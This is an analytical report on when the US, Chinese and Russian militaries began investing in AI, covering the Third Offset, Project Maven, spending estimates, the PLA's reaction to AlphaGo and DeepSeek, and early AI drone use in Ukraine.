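Holding back is the better choice when 3p is larger than this, which means when p > 2 − d.

If d is less than 1, the government races even if it is sure the rival will hold back. If d is more than 2, it holds back even if it is sure the rival will race. In between, the decision depends on p, how likely it thinks the rival is to hold back. If d is 1.5, for example, the government should hold back when p is more than 50%. Talks can change the outcome only in this middle range, by raising p.

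R1 gave American officials little reason to raise their estimate of d, and it may have made a rival that had just caught up seem less likely to hold back. Mythos and the summer's incidents did give them good reason to raise it, but the new chip restrictions of November 2026 suggest that they did not think d was high enough to stop competing.

Governments can compete over chips and still warn each other about accidents, because a warning channel barely reduces either side's advantage. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the United States and China could manage. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. R1 probably greatly strengthened that belief.

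## When did the United States military begin to invest in AI against rivals?

The Pentagon named Russia and China as the reason for a new technology strategy in November 2014, and by December 2015 its leaders had put AI at the centre of that strategy. Both dates come before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI project, followed in April 2017. It is much harder to say when spending began, because the published figures cover very different things.

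### Rivals first, AI a year later

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the strategy in California on 15 November 2014. He called it the Defense Innovation Initiative, but it became better known as the Third Offset Strategy. In Pentagon jargon, an offset is a way to make up for a rival's strength without matching it tank for tank. In the 1950s the United States planned to use small nuclear weapons against the much larger Soviet army. From the 1970s it developed guided missiles, stealth aircraft and the networks that connected them. By 2014 Russia and China had accurate long-range missiles too, so the United States could no longer count on being able to move its ships and aircraft close to either country in a war.

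The following week Hagel wrote in Defense One (2014) that Russia and China had been investing heavily in weapons designed to blunt America's technological edge. But his response did not yet include AI. According to The Japan Times' *Hagel announces push to boost U.S. military's technological edge* (2014), the technologies he listed in his speech were robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturisation, big data and 3D printing.

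Robert Work, who became deputy secretary of defense in May 2014, did most to bring AI into the strategy. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin et al., 2021) traces his ideas to earlier work outside government. Between 1995 and 2000, a think tank he later joined helped run wargames that made heavy use of unmanned vehicles against an opponent modelled on a rising China. In January 2014, when he was head of the think tank CNAS, Work co-wrote a report on preparing for war in "the robotic age". American planning for a robotic war with China therefore began almost two decades before Hagel's speech, although the wargames did not commit the military to buying anything.

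Back at the Pentagon, Work spent the second half of 2014 studying Russian and Chinese forces. A study by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, then convinced him that autonomous machines guided by AI could restore the American advantage.

He made the case in public on 14 December 2015, in a speech printed as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). Work said that advances in AI and autonomy would make the new strategy possible, and he listed five things the Pentagon wanted to build:

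- learning systems that find patterns in huge amounts of data, or respond to attacks too fast for people to handle
- machines that help people decide, such as the F-35 fighter's helmet, which combines data from all around the aircraft into one display
- equipment that assists soldiers, such as wearable electronics
- teams of people and unmanned vehicles
- partly autonomous weapons that keep working when an enemy jams their signals.

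A network was to connect all of these. In Work's example, American forces fire seven missiles at a group of enemy ships, and one flies high to watch how the ships defend themselves. It reports anything new over the network, and a learning system works out a response. A commander can then change the software of the next seven missiles before they launch. Work admitted that many people in the Pentagon doubted anyone could build such a network or protect it from attack.

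AlphaGo cannot have triggered any of this, because when Work spoke, DeepMind had not yet announced its win over Fan Hui, and the match in Seoul was three months away. The game Work mentioned was chess, which a computer had mastered in 1997.

The speech is also good evidence that the Pentagon was reacting to rivals. Work said that China was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy, and he quoted the head of the Russian General Staff, who expected to have a fully robotic unit soon. But most of the threats Work described were missiles, jamming and cyberattacks. The Pentagon wanted AI mainly to overcome these threats, only partly to keep up with Russian and Chinese AI. In Huntington's terms, AI was a complementary weapon, like a fighter built to shoot down bombers.

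Breaking Defense, reporting on the speech, called AI the "emerging answer" from studies still under way. Work was more definite by the following autumn. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Restoring the Asymmetry* describes a 2016 speech to an Air Force audience in which he put autonomy and AI among the key technologies of the Third Offset. AI thus became central to the strategy during 2015, about a year after Hagel named the rivals.

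The White House was slower to accept the rivalry. According to Gentile and his colleagues, President Obama's officials avoided describing China as a potential adversary until the end of his second term because they were trying to improve relations. The Pentagon made competition with China and Russia its official priority in January 2018, under President Trump, in a National Defense Strategy that also named AI as a key technology. Much of this history comes from interviews with Work and his aides, who had reason to see the 2018 strategy as their own victory, though there is a transcript of the 2015 speech.

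### From panels to Project Maven

In the autumn of 2014, Work set up a panel of senior officials to promote the Third Offset and a working group known as the Breakfast Club to prepare the panel's meetings. In 2015, the Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley to offer contracts to technology companies. These bodies influenced how officials thought and which companies they bought from, but none worked only on AI.

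Project Maven was a US military investment in AI against rivals. Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work's founding memo, dated 26 April 2017, opens by arguing that the Pentagon must make better use of AI to keep its advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's staff hired companies to train programs on hand-labelled footage to pick out vehicles, buildings and people for an analyst to check. By the end of 2017, American forces were using the first of these programs in the Middle East.

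Maven is still an awkward starting point for a race. Work was worried about China when he founded it, but its software was first used to find insurgents in Iraq and Syria, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2020). The backlog of unwatched video would have been a problem even if the United States had no major rivals. The evidence that officials meant to compete therefore comes from the memo, not from the system's first use.

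The project also showed how much the Pentagon depended on civilian companies. Google was one of Maven's contractors, but in 2018 thousands of its employees signed a protest, and the company decided not to renew its contract when it expired in 2019.

In June 2018 the Pentagon founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to bring AI to all the armed forces. Its first permanent director, Jack Shanahan, was the Air Force general who had run Maven. Early in 2022 officials merged the center with several data and software offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The new office was fully operational by June, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

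### What the spending figures count

In his foreword to Govini's *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence, Big Data and Cloud Taxonomy* (2017), Work hoped that spending data would show whether the Pentagon was "putting its money where its mouth is". Govini, a company that sells such data, counted unclassified contracts and found that combined spending on AI, big data and cloud computing rose from $5.6 billion in fiscal 2012 to $7.4 billion in fiscal 2017 (October 2016 to September 2017), or about 5.7% a year.

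That modest average combines parts that grew at very different rates. AI made up a third of the 2017 total and grew by 14.5% a year, roughly doubling from $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion in five years. Big data, the largest part, hardly grew. AI accounts for about two-thirds of the total increase.

But Govini defined AI broadly. Its 2017 total includes $558 million for virtual reality, mostly used in training, as well as $298 million for modelling and simulation, $258 million for supercomputers and $69 million for quantum computing. Together these are almost half of the AI figure. Spending on computer vision, the technology behind Maven, grew fastest, by 19% a year to $492 million, though some of that money paid for better cameras and sensors.

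Govini's figures also begin in 2012, before the Third Offset, so the strategy can't explain all of the growth. Brookings' *Technology and the “Third Offset” foster innovation* dates the official launch to the budget request that the Pentagon sent to Congress in February 2016, a month before the match in Seoul. The request included about $18 billion for the Third Offset over five years, with about $3.6 billion in the first year. The money covered many technologies besides AI. Two months earlier, Work had mentioned $12 billion to $15 billion for wargames, experiments and demonstrations. Breaking Defense reported this as the amount for fiscal 2017 alone, but he may have meant the five-year plan.

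The most widely quoted figures come from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which prepares reports for Congress. The January 2019 edition of its *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* put unclassified spending on AI contracts at just over $600 million in fiscal 2016 and over $800 million in fiscal 2017. By November 2019, the CRS had added $927 million for fiscal 2020, an increase of about 11.5% a year from fiscal 2016. The 2020 edition added $2.5 billion for fiscal 2021.

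The notes to the 2020 edition show that the series combines two kinds of data. The early figures measure money that officials had committed to companies. They come from Govini's contract data, apparently from only one part of it, called "learning and intelligence", which came to $863 million in 2017 and leaves out computer vision. The later figures come from the Pentagon's budget requests to Congress, so they measure money that officials wanted but had not yet been given.

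Bloomberg found just over $4 billion for AI in the fiscal 2020 request, more than four times the official $927 million (Acquisition Talk, *CRS report on artificial intelligence, China, and acquisition*, 2019). The budget had no single line for AI, so calculating a total meant searching hundreds of programmes and deciding what to include. According to Federal Budget IQ (2019), defence agencies did not release any details of their AI spending.

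Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, tested how much estimates of AI investment depend on what is counted. They searched the military's research budgets for a long list of AI terms, such as "neural network" and "speech recognition". These budgets are divided into programmes, which are made up of projects, and the researchers called the smaller pieces of work within each project components. They got about $5.9 billion for fiscal 2018 to 2020 when they added up only the components that used an AI term. They got about $11.6 billion when they also included the full cost of any programme or project whose description used one.

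For example, an Air Force programme that funds university research was due to cost $1.15 billion over seven years. Its description lists AI as one of several priorities, alongside subjects such as nanotechnology, but none of its six components mentions AI, so the wider method counts the whole programme and the narrower one excludes it.

| Count | What it includes | Amount, by fiscal year |
|---|---|---|
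| Govini, total | Unclassified contracts for AI, big data and cloud | $5.6 billion (2012) to $7.4 billion (2017) |
| Govini, AI only | Contracts for AI, with virtual reality and supercomputers | About $1.2 billion (2012) to $2.4 billion (2017) |
| Congressional Research Service | Some AI contracts, then budget requests for AI | Just over $600 million (2016) to $927 million (2020) |
| Bloomberg, in Acquisition Talk | AI across the whole budget request | Just over $4 billion (2020) |
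| Konaev and colleagues | Research only, by keyword | $5.9 billion to $11.6 billion (2018–2020 together) |

The only finding these counts share is that spending on AI was growing in the second half of the 2010s. None shows a clear starting year.

### How AI spending tripled, fell and halved in one year

Miller's 8% rule for arms races applies to total military spending, so it could not be used to detect an American AI build-up in the 2010s. Even by Govini's broad count, AI was about 0.4% of the Pentagon's budget in 2017, and the total budget fell for several years after 2012.

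The 8% threshold can serve as a rough guide for AI spending alone. Govini's combined total falls short of it, but its AI figure meets it on average. The Congressional Research Service's figures also meet it on average, at 11.5%, but more than half of the increase comes in the first year. From 2017 to 2020, they rise by no more than about 5% a year. The source changes within that period, so even that growth may not be real.

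The apparent increase from $927 million in 2020 to $2.5 billion in 2021 is mainly due to a change of definition. Konaev and her colleagues explain that the 2021 request contained $800 million for AI and $1.7 billion for autonomy. The Congressional Research Service says that the $2.5 billion includes autonomy, but it presents that figure alongside the $927 million, which does not. For 2020, the Pentagon had listed $3.7 billion for unmanned and autonomous projects separately.

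| What is compared | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone, then AI with autonomy | $927 million | $2.5 billion | +170% |
| AI alone in both years | $927 million | $800 million | −14% |
| AI with autonomy in both years | $4.6 billion | $2.5 billion | −46% |

Spending can therefore appear to have almost tripled, fallen slightly or nearly halved between the same two budgets. The last comparison is also unreliable, because the Pentagon may have changed what it counted as autonomy. But the headline increase reflects the addition of a category, so it does not show that an American AI build-up began in 2021.

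The overlap between AI and autonomy makes this easy to miss. Konaev and her colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the money for AI research also went to work on autonomy, while less than a third of the money for autonomy involved AI. A robot can follow fixed rules without machine learning, and some AI programs, such as those that translate intercepted messages, don't control a vehicle.

### The Pentagon after ChatGPT

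The Pentagon's requests for AI money do not suggest that ChatGPT started a military race. Its request rose from $874 million for fiscal 2022 to $1.8 billion for fiscal 2024, but the armed forces had prepared most of the 2024 request during 2022. The Pentagon sent it to Congress in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A year later, after officials had had plenty of time to react to ChatGPT, they again asked for $1.8 billion.

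Contract data seem to show a much stronger reaction. In *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government*, Larson, Denford and colleagues (2024) searched for federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their descriptions and compared the five years up to August 2022 with the following year. The potential value of the Defense Department's contracts rose from $269 million to $4.323 billion, which they call a turning point.

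Potential value is the most that the government could spend under a contract. Across all departments, Larson and his colleagues found 226 new contracts with a potential value of $15 million each and 25 with a potential value of $30 million each. Together these allow about $4.1 billion of spending, but officials had not yet committed any money to them. The researchers suspect that officials chose the largest amounts they had authority to sign for so that they could add money later. Without these contracts, total potential value across the government would have risen only from $355 million to about $420 million.

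The money departments had actually committed rose from $261 million to $675 million. The later figure seems to include the older contracts, so that one year added about $414 million, compared with an average of $52 million a year before. This is the best spending evidence that something changed around the time of ChatGPT. But the figures include civilian departments, and the year began three months before ChatGPT came out. The search also depends on how officials describe what they buy, and in 2023 they had more reason than before to put "AI" in the description of a data-analysis contract.

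The Pentagon first responded directly to language models on 10 August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Task Force Lima. The group studied where the armed forces could use generative AI and what might go wrong, such as a chatbot generating false information or revealing secrets. In December 2024 the Pentagon replaced it with a small team that had about $100 million for trials.

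Eighteen days after creating the task force, Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. She presented it as an answer to China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people, and it cost about $500 million a year. The task force, which the Pentagon had created that same month because of language models, had far less money.

Large contracts for language models came in the summer of 2025, when the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. These amounts are also ceilings. The Pentagon committed just under $2 million, or 1% of the maximum, when it signed with OpenAI. That December it opened GenAI.mil, a website meant to give its roughly three million staff access to commercial chatbots, starting with Google's Gemini.

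In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that treats military AI as a race in which speed decides the winner. It names seven projects, from drone swarms to AI agents for office work, and requires officials to make the latest commercial models available for military use within 30 days of their public release.

ChatGPT slowly changed which kind of AI the Pentagon wanted. After its release, officials took more than eight months to create a study group (Task Force Lima), about two and a half years to sign the large contracts, and three years to offer chatbots to all personnel. ChatGPT probably prompted the task force, but it was an indirect cause of the contracts, which also came after DeepSeek's R1 and a change of president. The Pentagon's investment in AI against rivals had begun up to eight years before ChatGPT's release.

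### The drone budget

The largest sums came later and were mostly for drones. For fiscal 2026, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including $9.4 billion for unmanned aircraft. For fiscal 2027, it requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

Most of the 2027 money is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that replaced Replicator. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) puts the group's share at $54.6 billion, slightly more than the Pentagon's figure for all of this work. The group's budget would be about 240 times the $225.9 million it received in fiscal 2026.

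That comparison exaggerates the growth. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" all spending on unmanned systems for the first time, including training, operations and maintenance. Some of this money would previously have been in the Army, Navy and Air Force budgets. The $13.4 billion for 2026 is a better starting point and implies a fourfold increase, though those two totals may not cover the same things either.

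The money was also far from certain when the Pentagon requested it. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that most of it depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget laws by a simple majority. If Congress did not pass such a law, the Pentagon would have to find the money elsewhere or do without it.

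Even so, the request is a big change in what the Pentagon says it wants. Hegseth also announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*. But it is hard to connect any of this to ChatGPT. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, explained the request by saying that drones were "rapidly reshaping the modern battlefield". By then, Ukraine and Russia had been fighting with huge numbers of drones for years, many of them flown by human pilots with little or no AI.

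The total defence request for 2027 is $1.5 trillion, 42% more than the previous year's budget. That is well above the 8% threshold, but Miller's rule requires three such years in a row from both rivals. The total also covers everything from soldiers' pay to warships, so a historian who relied on it could easily find an arms race in 2027 but couldn't tell whether AI had anything to do with it.

### What the budgets leave out

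Classified programmes are the largest gap in the evidence. Govini counted only unclassified contracts, and the Congressional Research Service's figures also exclude classified spending. The Pentagon spends tens of billions of dollars a year on secret work, which probably includes some of its most advanced AI. If secret spending on AI began earlier than public spending, or grew faster, every date based on published budgets is too late.

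AI inside larger weapons is hard to find even when nothing is secret. For example, the Pentagon buys the F-35's helmet as part of the aircraft. Konaev and her colleagues cite a count of at least 154 weapon systems worldwide that perform some part of targeting by themselves, such as tracking targets or choosing which to deal with first. Many of those weapons predate the current interest in AI, and their software rarely has its own budget line.

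Contract ceilings cause the opposite error by making spending look larger than it is. A contract worth "up to" $200 million may end after the government has spent only a few million, and reporters seldom go back to check. The most useful figure is the amount the government has paid, but it is published last and gets the least publicity.

The Pentagon also considers its rivals when deciding what to publish. Work said in December 2015 that the Pentagon would "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage", and that he wanted competitors to wonder what it was hiding. His speeches were therefore partly meant for officials in Moscow and Beijing, who had to decide how much of the Third Offset to believe.

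## When did the Chinese and Russian militaries turn to AI?

By 2015, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Chinese officers were describing AI as the next stage of military modernisation. Russia's defence ministry approved a programme for military robots in December 2014, although remote-controlled robots need no AI. Neither country publishes a military AI budget, so it is easier to date their armed forces' interest in AI than their spending on it.

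### The third stage

*Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) explains that the PLA divides its modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization, a priority from the 1980s, gave troops armoured vehicles and other modern equipment. Informatization, from the 1990s, added networks, sensors and precision weapons. Intelligentization is the shift to wars in which AI is central. The PLA said it had "basically achieved" mechanization only in 2020, when it was already buying AI.

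The table lists the main Chinese documents, with the foreign events that might have influenced them in italics.

| Date | Document or event | What it meant for AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | *Hagel announces the Third Offset Strategy* | Robotics and autonomy, but not yet AI |
| Late 2014 and early 2015 | Chinese military writers assess the strategy | Mostly about cost and American intentions |
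| 2015 | Article by Major General Wang Kebin | Calls intelligentization the latest stage of China's "information revolution" |
| May 2015 | Defence white paper | Mentions intelligent weapons |
| December 2015 | *Work puts AI at the centre of the Third Offset* | |
| December 2015 | *People's Daily* profiles Liu Zhong, a military engineer | Software as an "external brain" for commanders |
| 28 January 2016 | *PLA Daily* article on the "intelligentization military revolution" | AI as the basis of a new kind of war |
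| 9–15 March 2016 | *AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol* | |
| 2 April 2016 | Summary of a military workshop on the match | AI in command decisions |
| August 2016 | Article by the Joint Staff Department | Calls for AI in planning and command |
| October 2017 | Xi Jinping's report to the Party congress | Calls for faster military intelligentization |

Wang Kebin ran the department responsible for informatization in the PLA's General Staff. According to Kania's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017), he thought the armed forces had adopted digital equipment and then networks, and that intelligent systems came next. He was extending a sequence his colleagues already used. The white paper didn't go as far. Its official English version calls the new weapons "smart", but the PLA was still to prepare for "informationized local wars", so AI had not yet changed the kind of war that China expected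 to fight.

Some units may have been using AI products by then. The speech-recognition company iFlytek received a licence to supply the PLA in February 2014, nine months before Hagel's speech and two years before AlphaGo's match in Seoul. The licence doesn't show what the company sold or when.

### What Chinese officers made of the Third Offset

Chinese military writers began assessing the American strategy almost immediately. In *Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"*, Wood (2016) describes an article by two air force academics, Wang Peng and Shao Dan, who thought the strategy mainly expanded existing American policy towards China. They expected it to be expensive, and doubted that the United States could keep its lead when technology spreads so easily. Wood dates the article to the day of Hagel's speech, which is probably a mistake. In December 2014 the magazine *Modern Military*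 ran a headline on whether the strategy was a hope or a fantasy. Early in 2015 Ye Jianjun, who taught at a PLA academy, dismissed it as "Cold War thinking".

None of this was yet a Chinese plan for AI. Wood points out that China was still working on technologies the United States had developed in its previous offset, such as stealth aircraft and a satellite navigation system. Chinese officers therefore had good reason to study the strategy without copying it.

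Pang Hongliang's *PLA Daily* article of 28 January 2016 is better evidence of American influence on Chinese thinking about AI. It appeared 45 days after Robert Work's speech on AI and autonomy, and Kania cites it as an example of how closely the PLA studied American military innovation. DeepMind had announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui only the day before, so it is very unlikely that Pang was responding to that when he wrote about a military revolution.

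*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), the main American study of the PLA's early thinking on AI, attributes this close attention to fear of falling behind again. The PLA had been slow to adopt information technology, and its writers worried about a new "generational gap" and even a "technological surprise attack" by the United States. But they also saw an opportunity, because China's AI companies were already among the best in the world. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the military's science and technology commission, compared AI to a bend in a road where a driver can overtake, and warned in March 2017 that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted."

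The Third Offset cannot have introduced the idea of intelligentized warfare to China, because Wang's article and the white paper both came out before Work put AI at the centre of the strategy. But it did give Chinese officers an American programme to measure themselves against, one that officials in Washington had said was aimed partly at China, and to that extent the PLA was reacting to a rival.

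### AlphaGo as a model general

The Chinese military responded quickly to the Seoul match. On 18 March 2016, three days after the last game, Chen Hanghui, an instructor at an army command college, published an article predicting a battlefield "singularity", a point at which fighting becomes too fast for human minds to follow. On 2 April the journal *China Military Science* published a summary of a workshop on the match and "the intelligentization of military command and decision-making". Kania found evidence of several other high-level seminars. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) remarks that the PLA usually learns from other countries' wars, but that its thinking on AI had been influenced "not by a war but by a game".

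Many officers already expected AI to guide vehicles and recognise targets. AlphaGo suggested that AI might also do some of a general's work. The program had judged positions, planned many moves ahead and found good moves that strong human players did not expect. One Chinese commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategy.

The comparison has weaknesses. Both Go players can see the whole board, they take turns, and the rules never change, so AlphaGo could practise by playing against itself. In war, a commander doesn't know where all the enemy's forces are, and both sides can move at once. Engineers also can't easily build a simulator that predicts how soldiers will behave under fire, and the PLA has little recent experience to base one on because it has not fought a major war since 1979. Some PLA writers recognised such limits and warned that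 AI was not "all powerful".

The idea still appealed to the PLA for reasons unrelated to Go. Its senior officers are reluctant to delegate decisions, and digital communications had made it easier for them to give orders directly to small units. Software that helped a few people at the top handle more information would suit this habit. It might also compensate for officers who lacked training or combat experience. But Kania points out that commanders who don't trust their subordinates may not trust a machine either, and the Party would not accept software that seemed to threaten its authority. In 2017 the Chinese internet company Tencent shut down two chatbots after at least one of them called the Party "corrupt and incompetent".

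The PLA was interested in software for command decisions before the match. Liu Zhong and his colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology were working on their "external brain" for commanders before December 2015. PLA writers had also studied Deep Green, a DARPA project of the 2000s meant to suggest courses of action to a commander and predict the results. In July 2016, four months after AlphaGo's victory, the PLA's leading war-game designer, Hu Xiaofeng, gave a lecture on intelligent command systems that analysed Deep Green at length.

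In an article of August 2016, the Joint Staff Department said that AI had "tremendous potential" for planning and command. The PLA was reorganising its whole command structure that year, and the article's stated purpose was to explain Xi's remarks on a visit to the new joint command centre. The department would have needed to say something about new technology even without the AlphaGo match, though the match may have helped persuade it to include AI.

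### Which influence was stronger?

By the trigger tests, AlphaGo accelerated the PLA's turn to AI. It could not have been the source of the general idea, because four of the documents came before the match. The speed of the response is plausible, since a journal can hold a workshop and publish a summary in under three weeks. The attribution test also favours some influence, because the workshop was explicitly about the match. After March 2016, the main changes were in the emphasis on command decisions and the number of senior people who were interested.

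The American strategy probably had a broader influence than AlphaGo, because it gave the PLA a reason to hurry and a list of technologies to consider. It also came from the armed forces the PLA measures itself against and, unlike AlphaGo, gave officers some idea of what the Pentagon would buy.

These influences partly overlap. Google owned AlphaGo, and Kania says the program demonstrated how advanced American AI was. A Chinese officer who was already worried about the Third Offset could have seen the match as evidence that the Americans might succeed. The same officer might have paid much less attention if a Chinese university had built the program.

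All of this evidence comes from publications, and Chinese officers may have had other reasons for what they wrote, such as promoting their own institutes or following a fashion their superiors had approved. Kania wrote in November 2017 that the PLA did not seem to have a formal AI strategy or an agreed theory of intelligentized war. Xi had called for faster intelligentization at the Party congress a month earlier, which gave officers an order from the top to cite. But his call came 19 months after the Seoul match and three months after China's civilian AI plan, so it could have had many causes.

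### How much does the PLA spend on AI?

The available estimates of Chinese military AI spending differ in what they count, and none covers the years before 2018, so they cannot show when the spending began.

*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) estimated that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars on all AI research in 2018. Acharya and Arnold had only low to moderate confidence in this figure, but were more confident in ruling out the tens of billions that some people had suggested. According to MIT Technology Review, they compared the finance ministry's spending report with government agencies' calls for research proposals and descriptions of funded projects. They estimated that defence research on AI received at most about 19 billion yuan ($2.7 billion), "and possibly much less". South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research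 than previously thought* reported that the gaps in the data were worst for defence.

Fedasiuk and his colleagues tried a different method two years later. They collected 66,207 notices that PLA units and state-owned arms companies had published between April and November 2020, of which 18,354 were public contract awards. They searched these for 14 terms such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. After removing 180 contracts that had little to do with AI, such as those for factory machinery, they had 343 left. They then estimated the PLA's total spending on AI equipment in three steps.

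- AI contracts made up 343 of the 18,354 awards, or about 1.9%.
- Equipment took about 41% of China's official defence budget of $209 billion, or about $86 billion.
- If AI's share of the money was the same as its share of the contracts, the PLA spent 1.9% of $86 billion on it, or about $1.6 billion a year.

The researchers call this a floor, because it mostly excludes research spending and many of the most expensive AI projects are probably secret. But it could be too high. The first step counts every contract equally, whether it is for toilet seats or combat drones. The equipment budget pays for warships and fighter aircraft, while the average AI contract was worth $240,000 and the largest $3 million. If AI contracts are smaller on average than other equipment contracts, AI's share of the money is below 1.9%.

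Only 205 of the AI contracts listed a price. These totaled about $49 million, so the researchers could directly observe only about 3% of the $1.6 billion.

The estimate also depends on which contracts are counted. Arms companies and research institutes awarded most of the contracts in the sample. Among those awarded by the PLA's own service branches, about 5% involved AI. Using that share instead of 1.9% would raise the estimate to $4.3 billion.

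Fedasiuk and his colleagues combine their $1.6 billion with the earlier ceiling of $2.7 billion and conclude that China's spending was probably similar to America's. But the lower figure is for equipment in 2020 and the higher one is for research in 2018, so they shouldn't be treated as two ends of one range. The American total also depends on what is counted. The studies Fedasiuk's team cites put Pentagon spending in 2020 at between $800 million and $1.3 billion for AI, plus $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. About a third of the Chinese AI contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, so a fair comparison would include at least some of the second American figure, which would make China's spending look smaller relative to America's.

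The contracts are more informative about what the PLA wanted. More than half of the 343 were for vehicles (121, mostly drones) or intelligence and surveillance (63). Another 38 were for maintenance and logistics. Command and control was one of the smaller categories, although PLA writers had discussed it more than any other use of AI after AlphaGo. Public contracts may understate the PLA's interest in it, since command software could be secret or written by military institutes.

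A later study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), used keywords and language models to find 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a value add up to $535.5 million. That figure is a sum of known contracts, whereas the $1.6 billion is an extrapolation, so the difference does not mean that spending had fallen since 2020. The average contract was about $256,000, almost the same as in 2020.

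The number of notices rose by 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, though the study gives the increase as 16%. Their value rose by 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. The figures suggest steady growth, but both periods came after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether it made any difference. McFaul and his colleagues also warn that public notices may not be typical of what the PLA buys.

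### From ChatGPT to DeepSeek

The PLA was looking for uses for large language models by 2023 or 2024. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, reviewed more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to companies in those two years. In one, the PLA asked for "large foundation models" that could work with text, speech, pictures and video from news and government sources. In others, it asked for software to predict political unrest, help choose targets or produce deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of people).

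Most of the requests had small budgets and gave companies three to six months to deliver, so the PLA seems to have been experimenting. The requests also don't show whether units received what they wanted. Probasco and her colleagues do not cite the individual documents, which are no longer online, so other researchers cannot easily check their reading.

Chinese military researchers also adapted foreign models. In 2024 a group that included staff from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions. They had built it from an early version of Llama, a model that the American company Meta lets people download. There was no sign that any unit had put it into service.

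DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made this kind of work easier because it was Chinese and a unit could run it on its own computers without sending secrets to an outside company. By March, a unit in Anhui province wanted a training system for cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack", according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Reuters' *DeepSeek Powers China's Military Drones, Robot Dogs* (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's rival model, Qwen.

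How the PLA uses these models is much less clear. The security company Recorded Future (2025) thinks the PLA is probably using DeepSeek for intelligence work, but relies on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a system. The Independent reported that DeepSeek was being used in military hospitals and training, settings the CSET researcher Sam Bresnick called a "controlled environment for experimentation". R1 probably triggered the requests that name DeepSeek and accelerated the PLA's use of language models overall, but by then the PLA had been writing about intelligentized warfare for about ten years.

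### Russia's robots

Russia started with robotics, setting up a research foundation modelled on DARPA in 2012 and opening a defence ministry robotics centre in 2014. The ministry's robotics programme of December 2014 was to run until 2025. It came a month after Hagel's speech, too soon to have been a response to the Third Offset, and more than a year before AlphaGo's match in Seoul.

Western writers often quote a Russian target of making 30% of military equipment robotic by 2025. Others give the target as 30% of combat power by 2030, which is a much vaguer goal. Neither version is strong evidence of a turn to AI, since both can include remotely controlled machines. The Uran-9, a small robotic tank that Russia tested in Syria, showed how far the army was from either target. In 2018 Russian military researchers reported that its operators had lost contact with it 19 times, twice for about an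 hour and a half.

On 1 September 2017, President Putin told school pupils that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". The remark soon became a standard quotation in writing about an AI arms race, and appears in the preface to *Battlefield Singularity*. But Putin also said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI, and promised that Russia would share its knowledge. He announced no military programme or budget, so as evidence of a race the remark is at most a statement of intent.

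In March 2018 Russia's defence ministry held a conference on AI with the Russian Academy of Sciences, which led to a ten-point plan for research and training. The national AI strategy that Putin approved in October 2019 was mainly about the economy, and the state-controlled bank Sberbank had led the work on it. The ministry had its own AI department by August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release and six months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

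### AI on the battlefield in Ukraine

Ukraine was using AI in the war within weeks of Russia's invasion in February 2022. In March its defence ministry began using facial recognition from the American company Clearview AI, including to identify dead soldiers. The armed forces also relied on Delta, a system that puts reports from drones, satellites and people on one map. Volunteers had begun developing Delta years earlier, during the fighting in eastern Ukraine, and engineers later added AI to recognise vehicles in drone video.

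AI took longer to reach the weapons themselves. Most of the small attack drones in the war have a human pilot, who watches the drone's video and steers it by radio. Near the target, hills and buildings may block the signal, or the enemy may jam it. From about 2023, both sides began trying to solve this with machine vision. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and a small computer on the drone compares each new picture with the last to keep the drone flying towards the target even if the link fails.

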